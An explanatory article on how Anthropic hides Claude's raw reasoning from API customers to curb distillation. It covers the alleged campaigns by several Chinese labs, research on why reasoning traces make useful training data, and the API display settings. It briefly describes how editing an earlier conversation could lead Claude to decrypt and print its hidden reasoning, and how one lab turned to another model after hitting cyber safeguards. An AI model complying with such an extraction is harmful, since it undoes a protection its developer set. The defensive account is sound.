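# How Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation

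## Distillation and how Claude's reasoning travels through the API

Claude is a family of AI language models that the American company Anthropic develops and sells. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, which describes measures that make it harder for rival developers to collect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers and train their own models on it. The company estimated, from what it called early evidence, that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent.

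A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and developers usually pay by the token. A company that wants to build Claude into its own product uses an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get responses back. The company's developer begins each request with standing instructions, called the system prompt, such as telling Claude to answer as the help desk of a particular bank. The request can also describe tools, which are functions that the developer's software can run, such as a search of an order database. To use a tool, Claude writes a tool call that names the tool and gives its inputs. The developer's software then runs the function and sends the result back in a further request.

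A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working can be long, and in it the model may try one approach, find an error and start over. The full text is called the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. Recent Claude models work this way, and the API returns their reasoning in a separate part of the response, the thinking block, which contains the encrypted trace.

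### Why the reasoning passes through customers' hands

Claude has no memory of earlier requests, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, this includes the thinking blocks along with the system prompt, tools and earlier messages.

Suppose a shop runs its help desk on Claude. The first request contains a system prompt with the shop's returns policy, a description of a tool that looks up orders, and a customer's question about whether a kettle bought forty days ago can be returned. Claude works through the policy, and the API sends back an encrypted thinking block, which the shop cannot read, along with an answer saying that the thirty-day limit has passed and the kettle can't be returned unless it is faulty. The customer replies that it leaks. The shop's software then sends a second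 request containing everything in the first, plus the thinking block, the first answer and the new message. Anthropic's system decrypts the block, so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning about the policy instead of repeating it. The API returns a second thinking block and a second answer, and the shop's software will include both in the next request if the customer has another question.

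Between the two requests, the reasoning sat on the shop's computers. Encryption kept the shop from reading it, but it doesn't stop anyone from storing the encrypted block, pasting it into another conversation, or rewriting the messages before it. Anthropic says that a user who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The company's rules on returned thinking blocks, which it calls preserved thinking, are meant to prevent this. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code, handle the blocks for their users.

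### Distillation with and without permission

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. A developer gives the teacher, normally the larger and more capable model, many questions or tasks, collects its responses, and trains the student to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out from scratch how to make a model that good.

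Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the post in which the company first named the labs it suspected, calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to distillation attacks, its term for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's capabilities without the developer's permission. These campaigns consist of requests that Claude answers, often from paying accounts, and don't require breaking into Anthropic's servers or stealing the model. The student model is trained the same way in an attack as in legitimate distillation. The difference lies in permission, concealment and scale, none of which is visible in a single request. A doctoral student who trains a small model on a few hundred Claude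 answers falls outside the definition, regardless of whether the terms of service allow it.

### The campaigns Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It says the labs used proxy services, which resell access by spreading traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

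The three campaigns differed widely in size. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and targeted Claude's tool use and agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself). When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges. It targeted tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had just over 150,000 exchanges, less than one percent of the total. Its requests covered reasoning across many kinds of task. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which produces scores that can guide another model's training, and rewrite politically sensitive questions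 to avoid censorship.

Anthropic said it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations from other companies that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific if described accurately, but Anthropic holds the records and its post does not reproduce them, so outsiders cannot repeat the attribution.

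Anthropic made more accusations over the summer. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a threat report published on 10 September, covers activity that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Its chapter on distillation names seven labs based in China and gives counts for five of them.

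| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Did likewise, and extracted reasoning traces |
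| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned reasoning traces to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax again, this time for running a proxy service through a shell company.

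The table is a poor basis for ranking the labs because the periods differ so much. The number of exchanges for DeepSeek's two weeks in July is about eighty times the number Anthropic attributed to it in February. The Alibaba figure is five times the one in the June letter, which covers a partly overlapping period. Either the traffic grew very fast or Anthropic got better at finding it, or probably both.

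It is also unclear how much of this traffic ended up as training data. Some of it served Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, who believed they were using those companies' own models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls quantity a pretty crude way to measure impact. It argues that fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is a research problem, and that researchers have seen many cases where a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

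Anthropic used Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai outside China, as the example in its October announcement. Zhipu allegedly rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June and said that most of them served to clean distilled outputs. In the same ten days, it counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of the operation that cleaned up captured reasoning for training. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data and write tasks.

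A separate campaign, shortly before the release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3, concerned cybersecurity. Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text, and wanted a strong model's solutions to them. Anthropic says they first tried Fable, its most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then took solutions from the top model of another US lab and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 primarily to evaluate and grade them. By Anthropic's account, then, the cyber skills came mostly from another lab's model, so the case is better evidence for a worry about distillation in general than for one about Claude's reasoning in particular.

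Public replies from the accused companies are hard to find. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) on 25 June. Zhipu's comments about GLM-5.3 date from August, before the September allegations, and relate to them only indirectly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company had also held back the open release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can run once they are public), citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said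 that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly done this before.

### Anthropic's reasons and the doubts about them

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its concern. One is safety. A lab that distills Claude gets a model close to the capability frontier without the work Anthropic puts into preventing misuse, and Anthropic fears that people will use such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In February it wrote of dangerous capabilities spreading "with many protections stripped out entirely". In October it wrote more cautiously that labs have in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". If the protections Zhipu described in August work, they would contradict the February claim but could be compatible with the October one. A company's list of its safeguards does not show how well they work, and people who download an open model can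 often remove them.

The other reason is strategic. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to keep a lead in AI, and Anthropic supports those restrictions. In February, it argued that distillation lets Chinese labs close the gap by other means. It said observers take the labs' rapid progress as proof that the export controls have failed, even though much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic added that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and concluded that the attacks strengthen the case for controls.

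Critics say Anthropic is protecting its position. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, who attributed the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called them an attempt to kick away the ladder. Tian also said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was using litigation to build barriers and keep a monopoly. Parts of this criticism are weak, because Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and objects to doing it covertly and without permission. It also made its February and June accusations in a blog post and a letter to senators, not in a lawsuit. Tian is hardly neutral either, since SenseTime was among the accused labs less than three months later.

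Anthropic still has a commercial interest in making these claims. By its own description, distillation lets competitors acquire its most valuable capabilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop, and any company would want to stop that, dangerous or not. The disclosures also serve as lobbying, since the February post argues for a particular trade policy and the June letter went to legislators. OpenAI and Google have complained of distillation too, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem, but they have the same commercial stake. On the other side, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the October announcement for a Chinese financial news site, relays Anthropic's statement that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic. If that is accurate, Anthropic lost money in the short run, but a company would also accept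 that loss to protect much larger revenue later. The loss is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic is acting out of commercial interest or concern about danger, and there is no strong reason to think that only one of them is at work. Neither motive settles whether the counts are right.

### From February to November 2026

Anthropic published its first allegations on 23 February 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to the model. WinBuzzer (2026) identified these as requests that Anthropic suspected of distillation. News of the letter about Alibaba came out on 24 June. Anthropic introduced preserved thinking with Fable 5.1, where it covers only API accounts opened on or after 31 August. The threat report came out on 10 September, and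 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 around 22 September. On 24 September it resumed charging for some requests that its safeguards block. Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared around 7 October, a few days before the announcement of 12 October. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, on which preserved thinking covers every API account.

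## Why reasoning traces are valuable training data

A developer can teach a language model to reason through distillation, which trains it on worked solutions from a stronger model, or through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. These attempts take a lot of computing power, and a model that never finds a correct solution has no successful attempts to learn from. A stronger model's reasoning traces supply good solutions from the start, including the working. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for unauthorized distillation.

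### How a student learns from a trace

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. To distill a teacher, the developer assembles examples that each contain a question, the teacher's reasoning and the teacher's answer. Training then adjusts the student so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. A number called the loss measures the remaining mismatch. For one example it is

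$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning, with tokens $r_1$ to $r_m$, and $y$ is the answer, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$. The symbol $r_{<i}$ means the reasoning tokens before the $i$-th, and $y_{<j}$ means the answer tokens before the $j$-th. The student's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that a student with those weights assigns to $a$ as the next token after the text $b$. The logarithm is natural. The first sum covers the reasoning and the second covers the answer, with the question as context for both. Some developers add a third sum for the question's tokens, but most leave it out because the student will have to answer questions, not write them.

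A token that the teacher wrote adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gave it only 0.01. The training software calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this across all the examples. With enough examples, the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher checks its result on a smaller case in a third of its solutions, the student learns to do so about as often.

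*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) calls this sequence-level knowledge distillation and describes it as common practice. An older form of distillation trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible token at each point. Interconnects points out that API customers can't use this older method because the API doesn't give them the necessary information. They have only the text, so it matters a great deal how much of it they can get.

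### One problem with and without its working

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. A teacher's full trace might read:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53 altogether. The multiples of 15 are in both lists, and there are 6 of them. 53 − 6 = 47. Wait, that still counts each multiple of 15 once, and the question leaves them out completely. So I subtract 6 again and get 41. Let me check the method on 1 to 15. The numbers there are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which makes 6, and the method gives 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, so the counts match.

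A summary of the reasoning trace might be that the model counted the multiples of 3 and of 5, corrected for the multiples of 15, and checked the method on a smaller range. The answer is 41.

The student learns from the answer alone to write 41 after this question, which doesn't help if the range extends to 200 and the answer is 80. Training on thousands of similar questions and answers might teach it a general method, but it would have to do the whole calculation before writing its first digit. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing out the steps gets around this limit because each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it in the next step.

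The summary is more useful because it shows that the multiples of 15 need special treatment and that a smaller range makes a good check. But it leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is that the 6 has to be subtracted twice. The student also learns to write whatever it trains on, so training on summaries teaches it to describe solutions in a few sentences rather than giving it the practice it needs at working them out.

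In the full trace, every step follows from text in the student's context. Most of the arithmetic is easy to predict and adds little to the loss. The word "Wait" is much harder to predict because the calculation looks finished at that point. Training on many traces with these corrections makes the student more likely to recheck a result at the right moment.

Some evidence suggests that sentences like this one matter more than the arithmetic. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research into "thought anchors", a small fraction of sentences in a trace that have an outsized effect on the final answer. Most anchors plan the next step or express doubt, while sentences that carry out a calculation have little effect of their own. Hartman and colleagues built a tool that finds likely anchors by their typical wording and alters them, and student models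 learned less from the altered traces than from the originals. Summaries tend to drop anchors because they add nothing to the content of the solution.

### Full traces compared with summaries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much worse a student model performs when it is trained on summaries instead of full reasoning traces. In its October announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment with a pretrained Claude model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The model scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, when trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, and 71.8 percent when trained on summarized reasoning.

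SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request. The model receives the report and the project's code from that time, and must change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, including tests that failed until the project's developers fixed the problem and tests that already passed. All of them must pass after the model's change. Human programmers screened the tasks beforehand and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

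The two scores correspond to 402 and 359 solved tasks. The student trained on full traces failed 98 tasks and the one trained on summaries failed 141, so full traces removed almost a third of the failures. The gap of 43 tasks is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the benchmark's particular selection of tasks. That calculation doesn't cover chance differences between training runs. Since the projects are public, the pretrained model may have seen some of the fixes before, but this would have helped both students.

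Full reasoning traces had an 8.6-point advantage over summaries on this benchmark, but measuring the total contribution of Opus 4.8's data would require the score of the same pretrained model without any of that data. If that score were 65 percent, summaries would have added about 7 points and full traces about 15, so hiding the traces would have removed more than half of the benefit. If it were 20 percent, summaries would have added about 52 points and full traces about 60, so most of the benefit would have remained. Training a student only on Opus's answers and code changes would be just as informative. A score near 71.8 percent would mean that the summaries were worth almost nothing as training data and that the benefit came from the answers and code changes.

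The student and teacher in this experiment also came from the same company. A rival lab's model was pretrained differently and may already be better or worse at the skill, so the gap for Zhipu or Moonshot could be larger or smaller than 8.6 points.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) includes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives its design and scores. The teacher was a GPT-6 Astra-class model working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and tested them on two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software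 such as the programs inside web browsers. The scores below come from the setting with the largest budget, about 520,000 weighted output tokens.

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
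| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Students trained on full traces scored 6 to 12 points higher than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. The order could reverse when students had fewer tokens to reason with. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6 percent. This is plausibly because a student that has learned to reason at its teacher's length may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, while one trained on summaries reaches an answer sooner. If so, full traces would be most valuable to a lab that can let its model reason at length, which is also how people use the strongest models on hard problems.

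The teacher did permitted work, such as writing software and defending it, while the benchmarks measured skills that an attacker could use. OpenAI concluded that large amounts of exact reasoning can pass on skills that go beyond the original work. If so, a student can learn some of a teacher's dangerous skills from its reasoning on harmless requests, even if the teacher was trained to refuse harmful ones. But without the starting model's own scores, it's hard to say how much of the 36.0 percent came from the teacher and how much the student would have reached with reinforcement learning alone.

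### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A lab that copies a model through distillation would probably go on to use reinforcement learning too. Javaheri and colleagues compared the two methods on the same school and competition mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone.

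Their explanation relies on pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2 percent, but its pass@100 is about 87 percent. Reinforcement learning can make those occasional correct solutions more common, but it can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k at high k more than reinforcement learning did, even though it raised ordinary accuracy less.

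One reason is that the loss becomes very large when the student gives a tiny probability to something the teacher wrote. Training therefore pushes the student to keep some probability on all of the teacher's approaches, including some it can't yet carry out without mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work. On this account, a trace is valuable mainly because it makes reinforcement learning more effective at improving the student, and an imperfect trace may do that nearly as well as the original.

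Javaheri and colleagues tested this idea by training students on approximate reasoning that another model rebuilt from summaries and answers. After distillation, these students performed worse than those trained on full traces, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, including when the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a problem for any company that relies on summaries to protect its reasoning. In the OpenAI experiment, by contrast, a gap of 8 to 10 points remained after reinforcement learning.

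The two findings are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. OpenAI trained one student directly on the summaries and gave it only light reinforcement learning, while the Oxford group first had the summaries expanded into something closer to a trace. The Oxford students that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and all the problems were in mathematics. In a mathematics problem, a few hints often determine the rest of the solution. A long security task has many more steps that can go wrong, and a summary may not contain enough detail to reconstruct them. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to carry over to long programming tasks, partly because a model produces many intermediate outputs that a customer can see during such tasks, but they did not test this. OpenAI's experiment is the closer match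 for the skills that Anthropic worries about most, and its result supports keeping the exact traces hidden. But it used only light reinforcement learning, and a determined lab would do much more.

### How many traces a student needs

In a frequently cited paper from early 2025 on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained six smaller student models on about 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the samples contained reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0 percent.

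Javaheri and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because the teacher models differed. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its time and many times larger than its student. The main teacher in the Oxford experiments was a 14-billion-parameter model, so there was less to learn from it. Distilling Claude or GPT-6 is much more like distilling DeepSeek-R1.

*s1* (Muennighoff et al.) trained a 32-billion-parameter student on only 1,000 examples, chosen from 59,000 questions for being well formed, difficult and varied. The traces came from a Gemini model that still showed its reasoning at the time. (Interconnects suspects that Google later hid it out of fear of distillation.) On the same 30-problem competition, the student went from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave 11, and training on all 59,000 gave 16. Careful selection therefore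 helped about as much as 58,000 additional examples, though a difference of one or two problems out of 30 means little.

The small number is less surprising because the student was already a capable general model that had seen a lot of mathematics in its earlier training. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the 1,000 traces mostly activated an existing ability by showing the model how to work at length and check itself. They could not have taught it much new mathematics. A lab that wants its model to handle many kinds of programming and office work, each with its own tools and typical mistakes, needs far more traces.

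Olmo 3, an open American model, had a dataset of 20 billion tokens for the stage in which a model learns from examples, and the newsletter Interconnects considers a tenfold increase very reasonable. By comparison, the thousand traces of *s1* come to a few million tokens. Interconnects also estimated how much text Moonshot and MiniMax could have gathered in the campaigns that Anthropic alleged in February. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange.

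The number of traces a lab needs therefore depends on what it wants to teach. A few thousand well-chosen traces can make a good base model much better at one kind of problem, and a lab that already has them gains little from a million more of the same. Quantity still matters for broad skills. The Frontier Model Forum says more generally that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and on the computing power available for training.

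### How much distillation depends on traces

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, doubts that distillation is as decisive as Anthropic suggests. In his reply to the February allegations, he called its benefits "very jagged", meaning large for some capabilities and small for others. A lab with no training process of its own for a skill can gain a lot quickly by distilling the best model in that area. Access to one particular model matters much less where a lab is already strong or where many models are equally good teachers. Lambert gave mathematics as an example of a skill that labs can now distill from many sources. Claude Opus 4.6 was worth copying because it was then unusually good at working through long tasks by itself, but he expected that advantage to fade within months.

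He also argued that most distillation is fairly mundane. A developer runs large amounts of existing text through a language model to clean and refine it into a small amount of good training data. Many models can do this, and it doesn't require hidden reasoning. *The distillation panic*, a later Interconnects essay, separates two uses of a stronger model. Developers can use it as a general source of data, having it write responses, judge which of two responses is better, or check answers for reinforcement learning, or they can use it to transfer a specific skill, such as mathematical reasoning or coding. Many projects combine several such stages, which makes the stronger model's exact contribution hard to trace.

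Lambert also argued that the strongest models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning. The student model has to generate the attempts it learns from, so even a very good model from another company can't supply them. Generating these attempts makes up most of the computing cost, so a lab that distills still has to pay its largest expense. Lambert concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in the abilities that Chinese labs added after pretraining, though he agreed that Anthropic was right to be concerned.

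The OpenAI experiment supports the point about reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, even a light round of reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 percent. The student trained on exact traces scored 11.8 points higher than that student before the round and 7.8 points higher after it. On ExploitBench, too, both students gained more from reinforcement learning than the difference between training on exact traces and training on summaries. The benefit of exact traces also varied, as Lambert would expect, and at the small token budget they produced worse results than summaries.

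But both laboratories chose skills for which Lambert would expect distillation to help. The leading American models had a clear advantage in long programming tasks and security work, and neither experiment included a skill that many other models could teach equally well. The experiments therefore cannot show how much the benefit varies across capabilities. They do show that exact reasoning helps even a student model that already has the summaries, and an improvement of 8 to 10 points is a lot for a lab trying to catch up. Lambert also wrote before Anthropic published its much higher counts for the summer, and he relied on the February figure when he judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model.

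His claim about ordinary outputs is harder to test with these numbers. Anthropic's student model reached 71.8 percent with summaries, which is consistent with his claim but could also mean that the pretrained model was already good at programming. Neither comparison covers using a model to grade answers, filter data or write practice tasks. Anthropic has accused Zhipu of using Claude for all three, and a lab can do them with just the visible part of Claude's responses.

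## What API users can still see of Claude's reasoning

No setting in the Claude API returns the raw chain of thought. Depending on the model and the request, a developer gets a summary of the reasoning, short notes on Claude's progress, or an empty field. Anthropic's main documentation page on the subject, *Thinking*, describes all three. In each case, the response also includes the reasoning in encrypted form.

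A thinking block has a `thinking` field, which holds any readable text, and a `signature` field, which holds the encrypted reasoning. The `display` setting controls only the readable text and does not affect the price or what carries over to Claude's next turn.

### The display settings

When display is set to "omitted", the API returns an empty thinking field. This is the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on the invitation-only Mythos Preview, and on every Claude model released since, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The setting suits applications that never show reasoning to their users, such as the shop's help desk. In the many applications that stream responses, displaying them piece by piece as they arrive, the answer starts to appear sooner because the API doesn't send a summary first. Claude still reasons before it answers.

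The value "summarized" fills the field with a readable account of the reasoning. It is the default on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and developers can request it on newer models. A developer might choose it to show users how Claude reached an answer, or to find out why a prompt keeps producing wrong answers.

A different model writes the summary, and Claude never receives it. Claude works from its original reasoning in the next turn, so a mistake in the summary can mislead readers but can't affect Claude's next answer. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends using them to improve prompts. On Mythos Preview, the summary starts from the first token, without a more detailed opening.

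The third value, "updates", is for agents, which work through long tasks by calling one tool after another. Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and some other recent models can write a progress update before a tool call to tell the person watching what they have just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, a user asks why a login test fails after an hour. The model writes that the program never renews an expired login token and that the model is about to edit the file responsible. Under "updates", the API returns these notes as text and leaves the reasoning itself empty. Anthropic introduced the setting on 1 September 2026 as a beta feature, so developers have to opt in with an extra line in the request.

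The customer sees only a summary of each progress update, usually a sentence or two long, while the encrypted block keeps the full text. The model writes at most one update before each tool call and may write none. It writes fewer in long chains of tool calls and when the developer has asked for more effort, which is probably when a person watching would most want them.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 respond to these settings in the same way:

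| Setting in the request | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| None, or "omitted" | Empty field | Empty field |
| "updates" | Empty field | Summary |
| "summarized" | Summary | Summary, which looks the same as a reasoning summary |
| Thinking disabled | Error, no response | Error, no response |

Every block in the first three rows also carries a signature. Fable 5.2 follows the same rules.

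The last row is there because neither model lets a developer turn thinking off. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists both as "always on", and the API rejects requests that try to disable it. Claude may still skip the reasoning when a question is easy, and then the response has no thinking block. Developers can influence this only indirectly, mainly through the effort setting, which controls how much work Claude puts into a response.

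Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, let developers disable thinking at all but the two highest effort levels. With thinking off, it occasionally wrote internal markup such as thinking tags into its visible answer. Anthropic treats this as a reliability fault, because the same problem can turn a tool call into plain text that never runs. Keeping thinking on also helps Anthropic hide Claude's reasoning, because stray reasoning stays inside the encrypted block. Developers can ask Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, but the API may refuse such requests.

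On Opus 5, the notes Claude wrote between tool calls came back as ordinary text. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, they now arrive as thinking blocks, which are empty by default. An application that streamed these notes to its users will stop showing them, and the developer won't get an error.

Opus 5.5 returns the notes only as summaries, if at all. This may make distillation slightly harder, because Javaheri and colleagues expected such intermediate output to help in rebuilding a model's reasoning. But Anthropic can't hide the tool calls, because the developer's software has to read them to run them. In a programming task they include the edits to the code, so a distiller still gets every step Claude took, though not necessarily the reasons for it.

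### One question under two settings

Anthropic's documentation illustrates the settings with a small arithmetic problem, to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. This is the largest whole number that divides both. The Euclidean algorithm finds it by repeated division, in which the divisor and the remainder from one step become the two numbers in the next:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
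$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The last remainder before zero is 21, so that is the answer. If a developer sends this question to Opus 5.5 and Claude reasons about it, the response has the following fields:

| Part of the response | "omitted" | "summarized" |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking block, thinking field | Empty | Names the Euclidean algorithm, lists the three divisions and gives 21 |
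| Thinking block, signature | Encrypted full reasoning | Encrypted full reasoning |
| Text block | Explanation of the method and the answer, 21 | Explanation of the method and the answer, 21 |

Hiding the summary conceals almost nothing here, because the visible answer explains the same method. The summary is probably also close to the full reasoning, since a routine calculation involves few false starts. But in the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the summary left out that the model had made a mistake and corrected it. Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas, which would be true in both cases.

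### Redacted blocks

The API can also return a redacted_thinking block, which contains encrypted data and no readable text. In documentation from Claude 4's launch, Anthropic explained that its safety systems occasionally flag part of Claude's reasoning, and the API then encrypts some or all of the block. Claude can still use this reasoning when the developer sends the block back.

Omitted and redacted blocks both look blank to a user. A developer can change the display setting to get a summary in place of an omitted block, but no setting makes a redacted block readable. Anthropic suggested that applications tell users that some reasoning had been encrypted for safety reasons and that this did not affect the quality of the response.

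Redaction mattered more when the rest of the reasoning was visible. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists redacted_thinking blocks only for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Claude 4 models, it instead lists encryption of the full reasoning in the signature. Anthropic's current documentation still tells developers to expect redacted blocks, so writing software that ignores them would be unwise. A common mistake is to keep only the blocks labelled "thinking" when resending a conversation. This silently drops the redacted ones, and during tool use the API may then reject the request because the latest response has changed.

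### Paying for hidden reasoning

Anthropic charges the same rate for reasoning as for the answer, whether or not the customer can read the reasoning. It bills for the tokens Claude originally generated. In the Claude 4 documentation, Anthropic said it didn't charge for writing the summary. The number of tokens billed therefore doesn't match the text in the response under any display setting.

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, and the summary comes to 250 tokens. Output from this model costs $20 per million tokens, so the customer pays

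$$(6{,}000 + 400) \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.128$$

With "summarized", the customer can read 650 of the 6,400 billed tokens, or about a tenth. With "omitted", the customer can read 400, or one sixteenth. The response costs 12.8 cents in both cases, including 12 cents for the reasoning. On Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens, the same response would cost 32 cents.

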